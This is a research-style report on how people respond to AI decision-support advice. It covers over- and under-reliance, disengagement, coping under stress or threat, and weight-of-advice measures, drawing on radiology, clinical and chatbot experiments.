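# Disengagement and egocentric coping in decisions made with AI advice

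## The decision, the advice and the ways a person can respond

Decision support systems give a person a prediction, a recommendation or an answer, and the person makes the final decision. For example, a radiologist reads a mammogram with a program's score beside it, a recruiter sees a ranked list of applicants, or someone asks a chatbot whether a claim about food is true. They can examine the advice, accept it unread, ignore it, or keep to a judgement they had already made. Psychologists and researchers in human-computer interaction study which of these people do, and why. Disengagement means settling the decision without examining the case or the advice. Egocentric coping means keeping to one's own judgement to manage the stress or threat that advice brings. "Egocentric coping" is a descriptive label, and no established psychological scale has that name.

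Most experiments borrow their set-up from older research on advice between people. In this "judge-advisor system", one party has to decide and another offers an opinion. The person deciding faces a case, may form a first view, sees or requests the advice, and then decides. Baines, Dalal and colleagues (2024), in *Advice from artificial intelligence*, review only AI that supplies input and leaves the decision to the human. They exclude programs that act by themselves until someone overrides them.

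Mammography makes a good running example because one experiment recorded nearly every step of the decision. In *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists’ decisions*, Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues (2023) had 92 radiologists read 15 mammograms each and score both breasts from 1 to 5 on BI-RADS, the standard scale for mammogram reports. The radiologists could click a button to see what was presented as an AI suggestion. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves and made 8 of the 30 wrong by one or two points. Participants opened the suggestion in 84% of the tasks. They scored the breast correctly 78% of the time when the suggestion was right and 28% of the time when it was wrong.

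### Right advice, wrong advice

Advice can be right or wrong, and the person can accept or reject it, so there are four possible outcomes. Accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice are the two good ones. Over-reliance is following wrong advice, as when a program scores a healthy breast as suspicious and the radiologist follows it. Under-reliance is rejecting right advice. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) gives the example of a doctor who rejects an accurate AI diagnosis, which could lead to the patient's death.

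These definitions leave out what the person thought beforehand. Suppose the radiologist had already scored the healthy breast as suspicious before she opened the advice. The advice was wrong and her answer matches it, so this counts as over-reliance, although the program changed nothing. Many researchers therefore look only at cases in which either the first view or the advice was right, but not both. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) names the four possibilities:

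| First view | Advice | Final decision | Name |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | wrong | right | correct self-reliance |
| right | wrong | wrong | over-reliance |
| wrong | right | right | correct AI reliance |
| wrong | right | wrong | incorrect self-reliance (a form of under-reliance) |

Researchers have not settled on one scheme. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found ten that used the simple definitions, ten that took the person's first view into account, and two that did something else. Over-reliance rates from different papers may therefore measure different events.

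Rates of under-reliance and over-reliance can also be hard to compare because their denominators differ. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), on teams who answered questions with the help of two AI systems, reports under-reliance in 3.9% of the opportunities for help and over-reliance in 1.7% of the cases where the humans were initially correct. These figures therefore don't show that the teams made twice as many under-reliance errors as over-reliance errors.

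In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) describe the usual definition of reliance as contradictory. The mammography experiment illustrates the problem. The radiologists got 64% of their scores right, while someone who copied every suggestion would have got 73%, so by that comparison they relied on the program too little. Yet on the breasts with a wrong suggestion they erred 72% of the time, which looks like relying on it too much. Guo and colleagues therefore separate the loss from following the advice too often or too seldom overall from the loss from following it on the wrong cases, which they call discrimination loss.

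### Engagement and reliance

None of these outcomes depends on whether the radiologist looked. Engagement is the effort a person puts into examining the case and the advice. Reliance is the extent to which the final decision follows the advice. The two can vary separately:

| | Decision follows the advice | Decision goes against the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **Engaged** | The program marks a spot the radiologist had passed over. She goes back to it, enlarges the image and agrees that there is a mass. | She goes back to the spot, recognises overlapping normal tissue and keeps her own score. |
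| **Unengaged** | At the end of a long list, a radiologist copies the program's scores into his reports and barely glances at the films. | He decided months ago that the program raises too many false alarms. He dismisses the alert unopened and keeps the score he gave at a glance. |

The man who copies the program's answer and the man who dismisses it are both disengaged, because neither has a reason for his answer that comes from this patient's images. The copier is wrong whenever the program is, and the dismisser keeps the answer he reached at a glance, even when a correct alert could have helped him fix it. Copying looks like trust and dismissing looks like scepticism, so a manager might worry about only one of them.

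Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues treat over-reliance and under-reliance as failures, and define them as agreement and disagreement "with no or limited reflective engagement". This makes disengagement part of the definition of each error, but their data give a reason to keep disengagement and error separate. When radiologists opened a suggestion that was too high and also scored too high, they had spent an average of 113 seconds on the mammogram, compared with 79 seconds across all tasks. They don't seem to have been skipping the work, even though they followed wrong advice. People can also follow right advice carelessly.

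Radiologists who use AI describe these different responses. Sriviboon and Jiamsanguanwong (2026), in *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, interviewed eleven radiologists in Thailand who use AI on chest X-rays every day. One described the engaged response: "If it flags something I didn't see, I'll recheck that spot." Another thought that newly graduated doctors were more likely to trust the output without question, though this was her impression of colleagues, not a measurement. Lebovitz, Lifshitz Assaf and Levina (2022) made a similar distinction between "engaged" and "unengaged" use of AI in three radiology departments.

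Engagement comes in degrees, and the table's two rows mark the ends of the scale. A radiologist who studies the film thoroughly but never opens the advice fits neither row well. She has examined the case, so she is not fully disengaged, but the advice has not helped her. Often she has just saved some time by skipping it. When participants in the mammography experiment reached a correct score without the suggestion, the breast was in most cases clearly normal or clearly abnormal, and they took 63 seconds.

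### Two senses of withholding judgement

A person who "withholds judgement" from an AI may be refusing to let it change an answer she already has, or she may be declining to answer at all because she does not know enough yet.

Professionals often refuse to yield to AI advice. *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* reports a survey of radiologists who had worked with a tool for detecting bleeding in the brain. They were willing to trust the tool much more often when it agreed with their own reading than when it conflicted with it. If they act as they answered, the tool can make them more confident in their readings but will seldom lead them to change one. Whether that is a mistake depends on how often the tool is right when it disagrees with them.

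A person who declines to answer, or suspends judgement, asks for another image or waits for more information, which leaves no final answer to compare with the advice. BI-RADS has a category for this, 0 (incomplete assessment), but the mammography experiment left it out because the design allowed only complete assessments. Other studies also omit this option. In *Passing the Buck to AI*, Mei, Pang and colleagues (2025) asked 810 volunteers to sort statements about food into facts and myths, with no third option. Guo and colleagues' mathematical model lets the decision-maker choose only between her own recommendation and the AI's. Researchers can learn a good deal from such designs about who yields to a machine, but almost nothing about who would have preferred to say "I don't know".

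Suspending judgement also does not prove that a person is engaged. A radiologist may ask for another image after studying the first carefully, or only to put off dealing with the case.

### What the common measures catch and miss

*Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives formulas for the two most familiar measures:

- agreement fraction = final decisions that match the system's ÷ all decisions
- switch fraction = decisions in which the person switched to the system's answer ÷ decisions in which the two disagreed at first

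Two people can have the same agreement fraction but differ widely in accuracy. Suppose two radiologists each read 100 films and decide whether each patient needs a follow-up. A program suggests an answer for every film and is right on 80 of them. Reader A examines every film and every suggestion, and accepts 76 of the 80 right suggestions and 4 of the 20 wrong ones. Reader B examines nothing. He accepts the first 80 suggestions, gets annoyed with the program, and rejects the last 20 unread. Both have an agreement fraction of 80%, but A gets 92 films right. If the program's errors are spread evenly through the pile, B accepts 64 right suggestions and 16 wrong ones, and only 4 of his 20 rejections are correct, so he gets 68 films right.

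In that example accuracy identifies B, but it won't always. On a day when the program makes no errors, a careful reader who finds nothing to dispute and a colleague who copies every answer will both agree with it 100% of the time, and both will be correct. To tell them apart, someone has to watch them work or include some wrong advice.

People can also agree with advice by coincidence. In the food experiment, participants could choose whether to open ChatGPT's verdict on each statement. They agreed with 83% of the verdicts they opened and 67% of those they did not, though they could not have relied on verdicts they had not seen. The 67% is roughly what one would expect from people answering by themselves. Participants who did not look were right on 84% of the statements ChatGPT got right (six of the ten) and wrong on 43% of the statements it got wrong (the other four), which gives an expected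 agreement of about 68%.

The switch fraction avoids this by starting from disagreement. Guo and colleagues build their definition of reliance the same way, as the probability that a person chooses the AI's recommendation given that it differs from her own:

γ = Pr[ a = y^AI | y^AI ≠ y^H ]

Here a is the final decision, y^AI the AI's recommendation and y^H the person's own. When the two recommendations coincide, γ has no value. (Where answers lie on a continuous scale, *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) lists weight of advice as the usual counterpart.)

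Calculating the switch fraction requires an answer given before the advice, and 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed collect one. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) explains that without measuring performance before and after the advice, researchers cannot distinguish reliance from an answer the person would have given anyway. The mammography experiment has this weakness because every group was offered suggestions, so the drop from 78% to 28% could partly reflect harder films. The suggestions probably still caused most of the drop, since the radiologists' errors largely matched the suggested errors in size and direction.

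But asking people for a first answer has a drawback, because it makes them look at the case. Guo and colleagues openly assume that the person has her own prediction and consults the AI before deciding, and they find reliance hard to conceive of otherwise. The radiologist who copies the AI doesn't meet the first assumption, and the one who dismisses it doesn't meet the second. So the cleanest measure of reliance excludes the people in the bottom row of the table.

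Researchers use records of behaviour to find those people. The simplest measure is whether someone opened the advice, but a click is weak evidence of reading. Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues therefore made one panel of explanations close automatically after ten seconds, so that nobody could leave it open and ignore it, and counted only views of more than two seconds. By that standard, participants consulted the panel in 9% of cases.

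Time is a better measure, though it can also be misleading. *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display* (Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues, 2026) followed the gaze of three radiologists who read 180 chest X-rays twice, once with boxes around suspected lesions and once without. On films where the box was correct, the boxes increased reading time by 4.9 seconds on average, and the readers looked at more of the lungs. But one reader's median time on those films with boxes was 5.2 seconds, against more than 13 for each of the others, and this reader's answers matched the display on 94.6% of all 180 films. On the twelve healthy films with a false box, the same reader was right 16.7% of the time, compared with 58.3% without the box.

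That looks like disengaged acceptance. But this reader was also fast without the boxes (4.4 seconds), so the speed may be mostly habit. All three readers also did the session with boxes first, so some of the extra seconds may come from unfamiliar films. A gaze record shows where the person looked, not whether they weighed what was there.

Overrides, the cases where a person goes against the advice, are easy to count in a working system, but they aren't necessarily a sign of independent thought. A radiologist may override a suggestion after a second look at the film or with one irritated click, and both are counted the same way. In the mammography experiment, radiologists were wrong 70% of the time when their scores differed from the suggestion, compared with 36% over all decisions.

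### Four terms from the literature

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation despite other evidence, or without looking for any. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, an article on algorithmic advice in hiring, quotes the standard definition, which covers errors of omission (missing a problem because the system raised no alert) and errors of commission (acting on a wrong alert). In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, participants missed 28.7% more prescribing errors when the software failed to warn them than participants who had no such software.

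According to *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, definitions of complacency share three elements: a person monitors an automated system, checks it less often than the task requires, and performance fails as a result.

Algorithm aversion is a reluctance to use algorithmic advice, even when it is good. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey described it in 2015 among people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes. Baines and colleagues conclude that people tend to hold past mistakes against AI advisors more than against human ones. Algorithm appreciation, which Logg, Minson and Moore reported in 2019, is a preference for an algorithm's judgement over a person's. People can show either tendency whether they read the advice carefully or not at all.

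## Coping: how stress and threat shape the response to an AI

The radiologist who copies the program's scores and the one who dismisses its alerts may be tired or busy, but they may also be protecting themselves. A second opinion that contradicts a professional's reading can make her doubt her skill, and a hard case is unpleasant even when nobody contradicts her. Psychologists use the term "coping" for what a person does or thinks to manage such a situation. The main theories of coping predate today's AI systems, so they need some adapting to apply to AI advice.

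### What is at stake, and what can I do?

Richard Lazarus and Susan Folkman set out the best-known theory in *Stress, Appraisal, and Coping* (1984). They argue that whether an event is stressful depends on two judgements, or appraisals, made by the person facing it. In the primary appraisal, she judges what is at stake for her. She may see the event as irrelevant, welcome or stressful, and a stressful event is one that has done harm, threatens harm or poses a challenge from which she could gain. In the secondary appraisal, she judges what she can do about it with the skill, time and help she has. The two appraisals influence each other, since a threat looks smaller to someone who knows how to deal with it. A person feels stress when the demands on her seem to strain or exceed her resources.

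After appraising a situation, a person copes by working either on the problem or on how she feels about it. Lazarus and Folkman call these problem-focused and emotion-focused coping. She then appraises the situation again, and the cycle may repeat.

Suppose the radiologist has scored a breast as normal and the program marks a suspicious mass. If she believes the program marks every second film, she sees nothing at stake and dismisses the alert without stress, so she has nothing to cope with. But if she thinks she may have missed a cancer, a great deal is at stake, and her next step depends on what she thinks she can do. With time and earlier films to compare, she will probably return to the image. With forty films left and no idea how the program reached its score, she may deal with her stress instead of rechecking the film. She can keep her own score by telling herself that the program is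 oversensitive, or accept the program's score so that any mistake will be the program's.

Ansari, Abouei and Ghasemaghaei, in *How Does AI-Work Interaction Affect Individuals Behavior?*, use this theory to predict who will resist AI at work. They propose that people who see possible harm and feel they lack the expertise to cope will withdraw from the AI, while people who see possible benefit and feel capable will put in more effort.

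One difficulty with the theory is that almost any response can look like coping after the fact. A researcher who wants to show that people dismissed an alert because they felt threatened by it has to measure the threat separately or create it.

### The stress of having to choose

Irving Janis and Leon Mann wrote about a narrower kind of stress in *Decision Making* (1977). A person who has to choose feels stress because each option could lead to a loss she will regret. Janis and Mann describe her response as the result of four questions, which she need not ask consciously. She reaches the next question only if she answers yes to the one before:

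| Question | Response if the answer is no | The radiologist and the marked mass |
|---|---|---|
| Is it risky to carry on as I am? | She carries on without stress. | She takes the mark for another false alarm and keeps her score. |
| Is it risky to change? | She changes without stress. | She thinks an extra scan does no harm and takes the program's score. |
| Can I hope to find a better answer? | Defensive avoidance | The film is ambiguous and she expects to learn nothing more. She leaves the decision to the program, puts the case off, or collects reasons why her first score was right. |
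| Do I have time to look for it? | Hypervigilance | The clinic closes in ten minutes. She flicks between images and seizes on whatever answer ends the worry. |

If she answers yes to all four questions, she is vigilant, meaning she searches for information and weighs it before she decides. Vigilance needs some stress, because someone who sees no risk in her first answer has no reason to check it. If she sees no hope of finding a better one, she avoids the question.

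Defensive avoidance takes three forms in this theory. Buck-passing means leaving the decision to someone or something else, and procrastination means putting it off. Bolstering means playing up an answer's merits and playing down its risks. Bolstering is the closest older term for egocentric coping when the answer is the person's own and the risk comes from an AI's contrary advice.

Mann and colleagues later developed the Melbourne Decision Making Questionnaire, which has scales for vigilance, hypervigilance, buck-passing and procrastination. A typical buck-passing item reads "I prefer that people who are better informed decide for me." The questionnaire has no scale for bolstering, so researchers can use it to identify people inclined to hand a decision over, but not people inclined to defend an answer they already have.

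### Adapting to a new system

Anne Beaudry and Alain Pinsonneault applied coping theory to workplace software in *Understanding User Responses to Information Technology* (2005). In their model, an employee facing a new system judges whether it is an opportunity or a threat and how much control she has over the situation. These judgments lead to one of four coping strategies.

A radiologist who sees the program as an opportunity and has a say in how she works will try to get the most from it, for instance by learning which lesions it catches best. If the hospital has fixed how everyone must use it, she will settle for whatever benefit comes easily. A radiologist who sees the program as a threat but has some control will try to reduce the harm, perhaps by asking for training or changing which films go through the program. One who sees a threat and has little control will mostly look after her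 own feelings, perhaps by playing down the program's importance or avoiding it. Beaudry and Pinsonneault call this last strategy self-preservation.

Researchers have since applied the model to newer tools. *Adapting to generative AI* uses it to study trust in AI image generators, starting with interviews of 20 people about the benefits and risks they see.

The model also suggests why coping may be hard to detect in a single decision. A radiologist who felt threatened when the program arrived may have decided then that it was useless. Months later, she dismisses an alert out of habit. An experimenter who measured her stress at that moment would find none, although stress had produced the habit.

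### Buck-passers and ChatGPT

Mei and colleagues ran their food experiment to test whether people's decision-making patterns predict how they use AI advice. The 810 participants came from LabintheWild, a website where volunteers take part in studies and receive feedback about themselves. They filled in the Melbourne scales for vigilance, hypervigilance and buck-passing. The researchers left out the procrastination scale because they could not give people unlimited time.

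Participants imagined that a manager had asked them for a nutrition pamphlet for a children's health organisation. The statements in the study included myths such as "Pregnant women should be eating for two". After opening ChatGPT's verdict on a statement, participants could also open a short explanation. The instructions warned that the AI might be wrong. ChatGPT wrote its answers in July 2023 and got three of the 30 statements wrong. The researchers reversed six more answers so that they could show every participant four wrong verdicts out of ten.

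On average, participants opened the verdict for 30% of the statements and the explanation for 23%. High buck-passers, who scored more than one standard deviation above average, opened 33% of the verdicts. Low buck-passers, more than one standard deviation below, opened 25%. The three patterns compared as follows:

| Higher score on | Opening the verdict | Time on the explanation | Self-reported reliance |
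|---|---|---|---|
| Buck-passing | more often | less | more |
| Vigilance | no clear difference | more | no clear difference |
| Hypervigilance | no clear difference | no clear difference | no clear difference |

Participants who opened an explanation spent an average of 14 seconds before they answered. Each extra point on the buck-passing scale was associated with 0.4 seconds less, and each extra point on the vigilance scale with 0.53 seconds more. On either scale, people one standard deviation above average differed from those one below by about 2.4 seconds. Buck-passers asked for the advice more often but examined the explanations less, so counting only requests for advice would have made them look like the more engaged group.

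All these effects are small. Mei and colleagues report a marginal R² of 0.006 for opening the verdict, so the three patterns together accounted for 0.6% of the variation. The model accounted for 47% when it also allowed for other differences between participants and between statements. Participants evidently differed a good deal in how often they looked, but the questionnaire explained hardly any of that difference.

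The effect of buck-passing on opening verdicts also became only marginally significant (p = 0.06) once the researchers controlled for age, education, knowledge of nutrition and opinion of AI. Knowledge mattered much more. People who rated their knowledge of nutrition as average were more likely to open a verdict than people who rated it above average, and this gap was as large as the estimated gap between people with the lowest and highest possible buck-passing scores. Many participants may have looked up what they didn't know, which is a sensible use of advice.

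Mei and colleagues suggest that stress explains their results, because buck-passers tend to find decisions more stressful and might turn to an AI for relief. However, the study did not measure stress during the task, and its data are correlational. Buck-passers also tend to be less confident in their decisions, so they might have asked for advice out of self-doubt rather than stress.

When ChatGPT's verdict was wrong, participants answered correctly 23% of the time if they opened it and 57% of the time if they left it closed. Some of that gap may come from people opening verdicts on statements they found harder. When the verdict was right, they answered correctly 90% of the time if they opened it and 84% if they did not. High buck-passers got 68% of all statements right and low buck-passers 71%, a difference that was not significant. The experiment therefore supports the claim that buck-passers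 seek AI advice a little more and read it a little less, but it does not show that they decide worse as a result. Participants also could not question ChatGPT, and its answers date from 2023, so people using a current chatbot might look at its advice more often or read it differently.

One small result points away from buck-passing. Participants who had opened a verdict could click a button marked "Use the AI decision", but hardly anyone did. Most chose "fact" or "myth" themselves, even when their answer matched the AI's. Mei and colleagues think the button may have been confusing, or people may have wanted to keep their autonomy. If the second explanation is right, some people who let an AI decide still like to feel that they made the decision.

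### Seeing the AI as an opportunity or a threat

Mei and colleagues measured tendencies that people brought with them. Researchers can also test coping theory by changing how people appraise an AI and observing what they do. *Opportunity Versus Threat Appraisals of AI Aids* (2026), by Singer, SimanTov-Nachlieli and Bamberger, reports four such experiments. Singer and colleagues led some participants to see a powerful AI aid as an opportunity for employees and others to see it as a threat. Participants made a first decision, received a recommendation that contradicted it, and then made a final decision. The researchers played the part of the AI and made up its recommendations, a set-up known as the Wizard of Oz method.

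The researchers assessed engagement by how much effort participants put into seeking information before their first decision, and assessed reliance separately, by whether participants then yielded to the recommendation.

In the first experiment, employees estimated weights. Those who saw the aid as an opportunity put less effort into their own first decisions and complied more with recommendations that contradicted them than those who saw it as a threat. The other three experiments gave human resources professionals and medical students realistic tasks from their own fields, with the same result. The researchers traced the effect to a stronger preference for using the aid over deciding alone. In the last two experiments, this pattern appeared among participants with more experience in the field.

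People who believe a powerful aid is better than they are have a reason to follow it, so complying is not necessarily a mistake. The drop in effort beforehand is more worrying, because someone who has barely looked at the case has little to compare the recommendation with. This may lead to what Shaw and Nave call cognitive surrender, adopting an AI's answer as one's own with minimal scrutiny.

The result seems to contradict the prediction by Ansari and colleagues that capable people who see a benefit will try harder. But the two may involve different kinds of effort. A radiologist who welcomes the program may work hard to learn it and fit it into her day, but spend less time on each film before looking at the program's score.

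Comparing opportunity with threat also doesn't show which of the two changed people's behaviour. Opportunity may have made them relax, or threat may have made them work harder and resist. *Examining the Impact of Distinct AI Perceptions on Professionals' Task Effort* (Singer and SimanTov-Nachlieli, 2022), an early conference paper from the same research, helps separate these explanations because two of its experiments also had a control group. It reports that seeing AI as an opportunity lowered effort and raised compliance, and that seeing it as a threat had no such adverse effect. In the paper's survey, employees who saw more opportunity in AI admitted to more "technological loafing", or putting in less effort when the AI could do the work.

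If that holds up, the disengagement in these experiments came from good news about AI and had little to do with stress. This is consistent with coping theory, in which a person who sees a benefit and no danger has nothing to cope with. In Janis and Mann's scheme, she changes her answer without stress. But it would mean that people can accept advice carelessly even when they aren't using it to escape a hard choice.

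### Attitudes to AI in general

A person's attitude to AI in general is broader than her appraisal of one system, but one experiment suggests that a favourable attitude can have a similar drawback. In *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*, Pearson, Dror and colleagues (2026) asked 295 people to judge whether 80 faces were real or computer-generated. Each face appeared beside a prediction, which some participants believed came from an AI and others believed came from humans. The predictions were right for half the faces.

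The supposed source made no significant difference to how often participants agreed with the predictions. On average, they agreed with the AI's predictions on 48.4 of the 80 faces and with the humans' on 46.9. Overall, they agreed with 30.3 of the 40 right predictions and 17.3 of the 40 wrong ones. Pearson and colleagues take this as a sign that people used the guidance strategically, following it when it was useful and disregarding it otherwise.

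Their baseline suggests a less favorable interpretation. In an earlier study without guidance, people classified about 67% of faces correctly. Someone that accurate who ignored the predictions would agree with about 27 of the correct ones and 13 of the wrong ones. The guidance therefore seems to have raised agreement by about four faces in each case, as would happen if people relied on it slightly but didn't distinguish correct predictions from wrong ones. The comparison is rough because the baseline comes from different participants.

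People's reports of their own use of the guidance fit this reading. Those who said they always used it and those who said they never did agreed with the same number of correct predictions, on average 29.6 out of 40. But the first group agreed with 20.1 of the incorrect predictions and was 62% accurate overall, while the second agreed with only 14 and was 70% accurate.

Participants also filled in a questionnaire about AI, with one part on worries, such as "I find Artificial Intelligence sinister", and another on benefits. Among those who received AI guidance, people who worried less were worse at telling real faces from synthetic ones. Each one-point decrease in worry on the five-point scale went with a drop of 0.19 in d′, a measure of this ability on which zero means none. The group's average d′ was 0.87. Pearson and colleagues found no such relation among people who received human guidance.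 Answers about AI's benefits did not predict performance, so a lack of wariness may matter more than enthusiasm.

This evidence is weaker than the experiments on opportunity and threat because participants answered the questionnaire after the task, and the researchers did not manipulate their attitudes. Finding a significant relation in one group but not the other also does not establish that the groups differ. Still, both lines of work suggest that people who feel comfortable with an AI may examine its advice less well.

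### Threats to skill, standing and identity

AI can threaten a professional even when her job is safe. Reich, Wolfe and colleagues (2026), in *Work Design and Multidimensional AI Threat as Predictors of Workplace AI Adoption*, distinguish between threats that come from changes to the work itself and threats to a person's control, skills and status. If a radiologist sees herself as someone who is good at reading difficult films, a program that lets everyone read them well threatens that self-image, even though it helps her patients.

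SimanTov-Nachlieli (2024), in *More to Lose*, tested this idea in five studies. She led some participants to believe that they outperformed their peers, then asked how they felt about introducing a powerful AI aid for the same work. Those who believed they were ahead were less favourable than people with no such advantage, partly because they feared losing their standing. The fear is reasonable, since earlier studies of generative AI at work had found that weaker performers gain most from it. The effect appeared even in a study that offered no money for good performance.

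Another possible explanation is that top performers think they are better than the AI and don't need it. SimanTov-Nachlieli accepts that this is part of the reason, but her fifth study shows that it can't be the whole reason. When she strengthened participants' belief that future rankings would be stable, the effect reversed. If top performers had objected only because they trusted their own ability more, reassurance about their rank should not have changed their minds. However, the study measured attitudes before anyone had used the aid, so it shows reluctance to adopt an AI, not rejection of particular advice.

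Disagreement with an AI is closer to the radiologist's situation. In *Partner or Rival?*, Ansari and Ghasemaghaei (2026) ran an experiment with 432 employees in which an AI's recommendations conflicted with human judgement to varying degrees. More conflict produced more cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding beliefs that don't fit together. Dissonance in turn reduced people's motivation to understand the problem and increased their aversion to AI. This is roughly what one would expect if people withdraw from advice to escape discomfort. It also suggests that people lose motivation to think about a problem when an AI could help them most, which is when they are wrong and it disagrees with them.

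How AI advice is offered, and what depends on it, may also affect how threatening it is. Harari and Amir (2025), in *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening*, argue that unrequested help can threaten people's view of themselves and make them less willing to accept it. They studied this in two written-scenario experiments with 761 and 571 participants. Frank, Chrysochou and colleagues (2024) studied almost 4,000 consumers and attributed their reluctance to use AI in high-stakes decisions to a similar threat to the self. Written scenarios and consumer choices differ considerably from a professional's reading of a patient's film, but the findings suggest that people's reluctance depends on more than how accurate they think the AI is.

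### When keeping to one's own view is coping

The terms "disengagement" and "egocentric" come from different research traditions. Coping researchers have long used "disengagement" for giving up on a problem or turning to other thoughts, and the COPE questionnaire, which Charles Carver and colleagues published in 1989, has scales for both. "Egocentric" comes from research on advice, where egocentric discounting means giving one's own judgement more weight than its accuracy warrants. Mondrus and SimanTov-Nachlieli (2025) studied employees' "coping strategies in human-AI conflict" and linked them to personality and to appraisals of AI. This report uses the two terms together to group established findings about how people avoid examining advice and how they hold to their own answers, without assuming that stress is behind every case.

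Keeping one's own answer after seeing an AI's advice counts as egocentric coping only if it helps the person manage stress or threat, and often it doesn't. A radiologist who keeps her own score, for example, may know her own reasons but have no access to the program's. She may then give her reading too much weight without feeling threatened, which is an error in weighing the evidence. She may also be right to keep her score.

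A researcher could separate coping from misweighting by varying the threat while keeping the case and the quality of the advice the same. For example, the researcher could tell some radiologists that the hospital will use their disagreements with the program to rank them, and tell others that nobody will see the results. If the first group sticks with wrong answers more often and reports feeling threatened, that is evidence of coping. If both groups stick with them equally often, misweighting is the simpler explanation. It would also help to ask whether people feel better after dismissing the advice, since coping should bring relief.

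The evidence so far only partly tests whether threat leads people to reject AI advice. SimanTov-Nachlieli varied the threat to people's standing and found that their attitudes changed, but the participants had no advice to reject. Ansari and Ghasemaghaei linked disagreement to discomfort and discomfort to aversion. The 2022 experiments by Singer and SimanTov-Nachlieli included advice and a control group, and threat had no clear adverse effect. Egocentric coping is therefore a plausible explanation for some rejected advice, but it is better supported as an explanation of how people feel about AI than of what they do with a particular recommendation.

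What a hospital should do depends on why a radiologist rejects the program's advice. If she misjudges how accurate the program is, she may change her mind when she sees how often it was right on films where they disagreed. If she is defending her standing, the same figures are a record of her mistakes, and seeing them could make her resist its advice more.

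## Holding to one's own judgement: how people weigh advice

A radiologist who gives a program's advice too little weight may have made an ordinary mistake about evidence, with no threat to her standing involved. To study this mistake, psychologists usually ask for estimates instead of yes-or-no answers, because people can move an estimate part of the way towards the advice. They then calculate the weight of advice:

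weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Suppose someone guesses that a town is 100 kilometres away, hears an adviser say 160, and settles on 118. She has moved 18 of the 60 kilometres between her guess and the advice, so the weight of advice is 0.3. The weight would be 0 if she kept her estimate and 1 if she adopted the adviser's. Researchers usually round results outside this range to 0 or 1.

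People commonly give advice a weight of about 0.3. Pálfi, Arora and Kostopoulou (2022), in *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement*, trace the measure to a 1997 experiment by Harvey and Fischer, in which people estimated numbers of infected cattle from a map and then saw other people's estimates. The weights were mostly between 0.2 and 0.3. Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, call this tendency to favour one's own opinion egocentric discounting. Adding advisers doesn't seem to raise the weight much. According to Yaniv (2012), people give other opinions about the same total weight whether they receive two, four or eight of them.

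Whether 0.3 is too low depends on how good the advice is. If both estimates are unbiased and their errors are independent, the most accurate weight is:

best weight on advice = (own typical error)² ÷ [(own typical error)² + (adviser's typical error)²]

The best weight to give advice is 0.5, a plain average, when the two people are equally accurate. It rises to 0.8 if the adviser's typical error is half as large as one's own, and falls to 0.2 if it is twice as large. *Context of advice* therefore points out that someone who averages their own estimate with an expert's is also discounting the advice.

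### GPs and a cancer calculator

Pálfi and colleagues tested whether doctors discount an algorithm in the same way. They gave 157 general practitioners (GPs) in the UK descriptions of 20 invented patients with symptoms that could suggest bowel cancer. For each patient, the GPs estimated how many out of 100 such people would have the disease. They then saw the estimate from QCancer, a validated risk calculator, and could revise their own. GPs who wanted to keep their first answer had to type it again, so that nobody would keep it just to save effort.

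The GPs' first estimates were on average 16.5 points away from the calculator's, and their final ones 6.4 points away. The mean weight of advice was 0.54, one of the highest in the literature. Only 12% of the responses ended near midway between the two estimates, even though the mean was close to equal weighting. In 29% the GPs kept their first estimate, and in 27% they adopted the calculator's figure.

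GPs also moved further when the calculator's advice was further from their own judgement, though by a shrinking share of the gap. Near agreement, each extra point of distance went with about 0.78 points of movement. At a distance of 50 points, the fitted curve gives about 0.58 points of movement for each extra point. If the GPs had rejected opinions far from their own, they would have moved less in response to very distant advice than to moderately distant advice.

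The GPs were volunteers who knew that the study concerned algorithms, so they may have been unusually open to one. Even so, they probably gave the calculator too little weight. The researchers had limited the case descriptions to facts that QCancer uses, so the GPs had hardly any relevant information that the calculator lacked. Pálfi and colleagues therefore put the best weight close to 1.

### Why people discount advice

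One explanation is that people know the reasons for their own view but not for the adviser's. If so, they should give advice more weight once they know the reasons for it. Pálfi and colleagues told half of the GPs that the calculator came from a study of 2.5 million patients and correctly distinguished cancer from non-cancer patients about 90% of the time. This made no detectable difference to how much the GPs changed their judgements. But it was not a very direct test, because the GPs learned why they could trust the calculator in general, not why it gave a particular patient a high risk. Many GPs also liked such calculators already.

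Overconfidence is another possible explanation. The GPs gave a range that they were almost certain contained the right figure, and those with narrower ranges changed their estimates less. Overconfidence would produce this pattern, but GPs with good reason to be certain should also change their estimates less. The analysis also didn't account for how far each GP's estimate was from the calculator's figure, so some GPs with narrow ranges may have moved less because they were already closer to it.

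A third possible explanation is anchoring, in which people start from their first number and adjust it too little. Anchoring can't fully explain the pattern, because people respond to the quality of the adviser. When Yaniv and Kleinberger paired people with a poor or a good adviser and let them learn from feedback which kind they had, the average weight was 0.26 for the poor adviser and 0.52 for the good one. Anchoring also doesn't easily explain why so many GPs either kept their first estimate exactly or moved all the way to the algorithm's. A better test would compare people who state a first estimate with people who don't. Pálfi and colleagues expect those who don't to finish closer to the algorithm, but they did not run that comparison.

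These explanations are compatible, and none of them requires a threat to identity. The same person can discount advice because she knows her own reasons better, is too sure of them, and started from her own estimate.

### How far advice should move a probability

The averaging rule works for quantities such as distances. For the probability of a disease, the usual benchmark is Bayes' rule, which is easiest to use with odds. Odds are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. The likelihood ratio of a piece of advice is how many times more likely that advice would be if the disease were present than if it were absent. If the advice is independent of what the person already knows, then:

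new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

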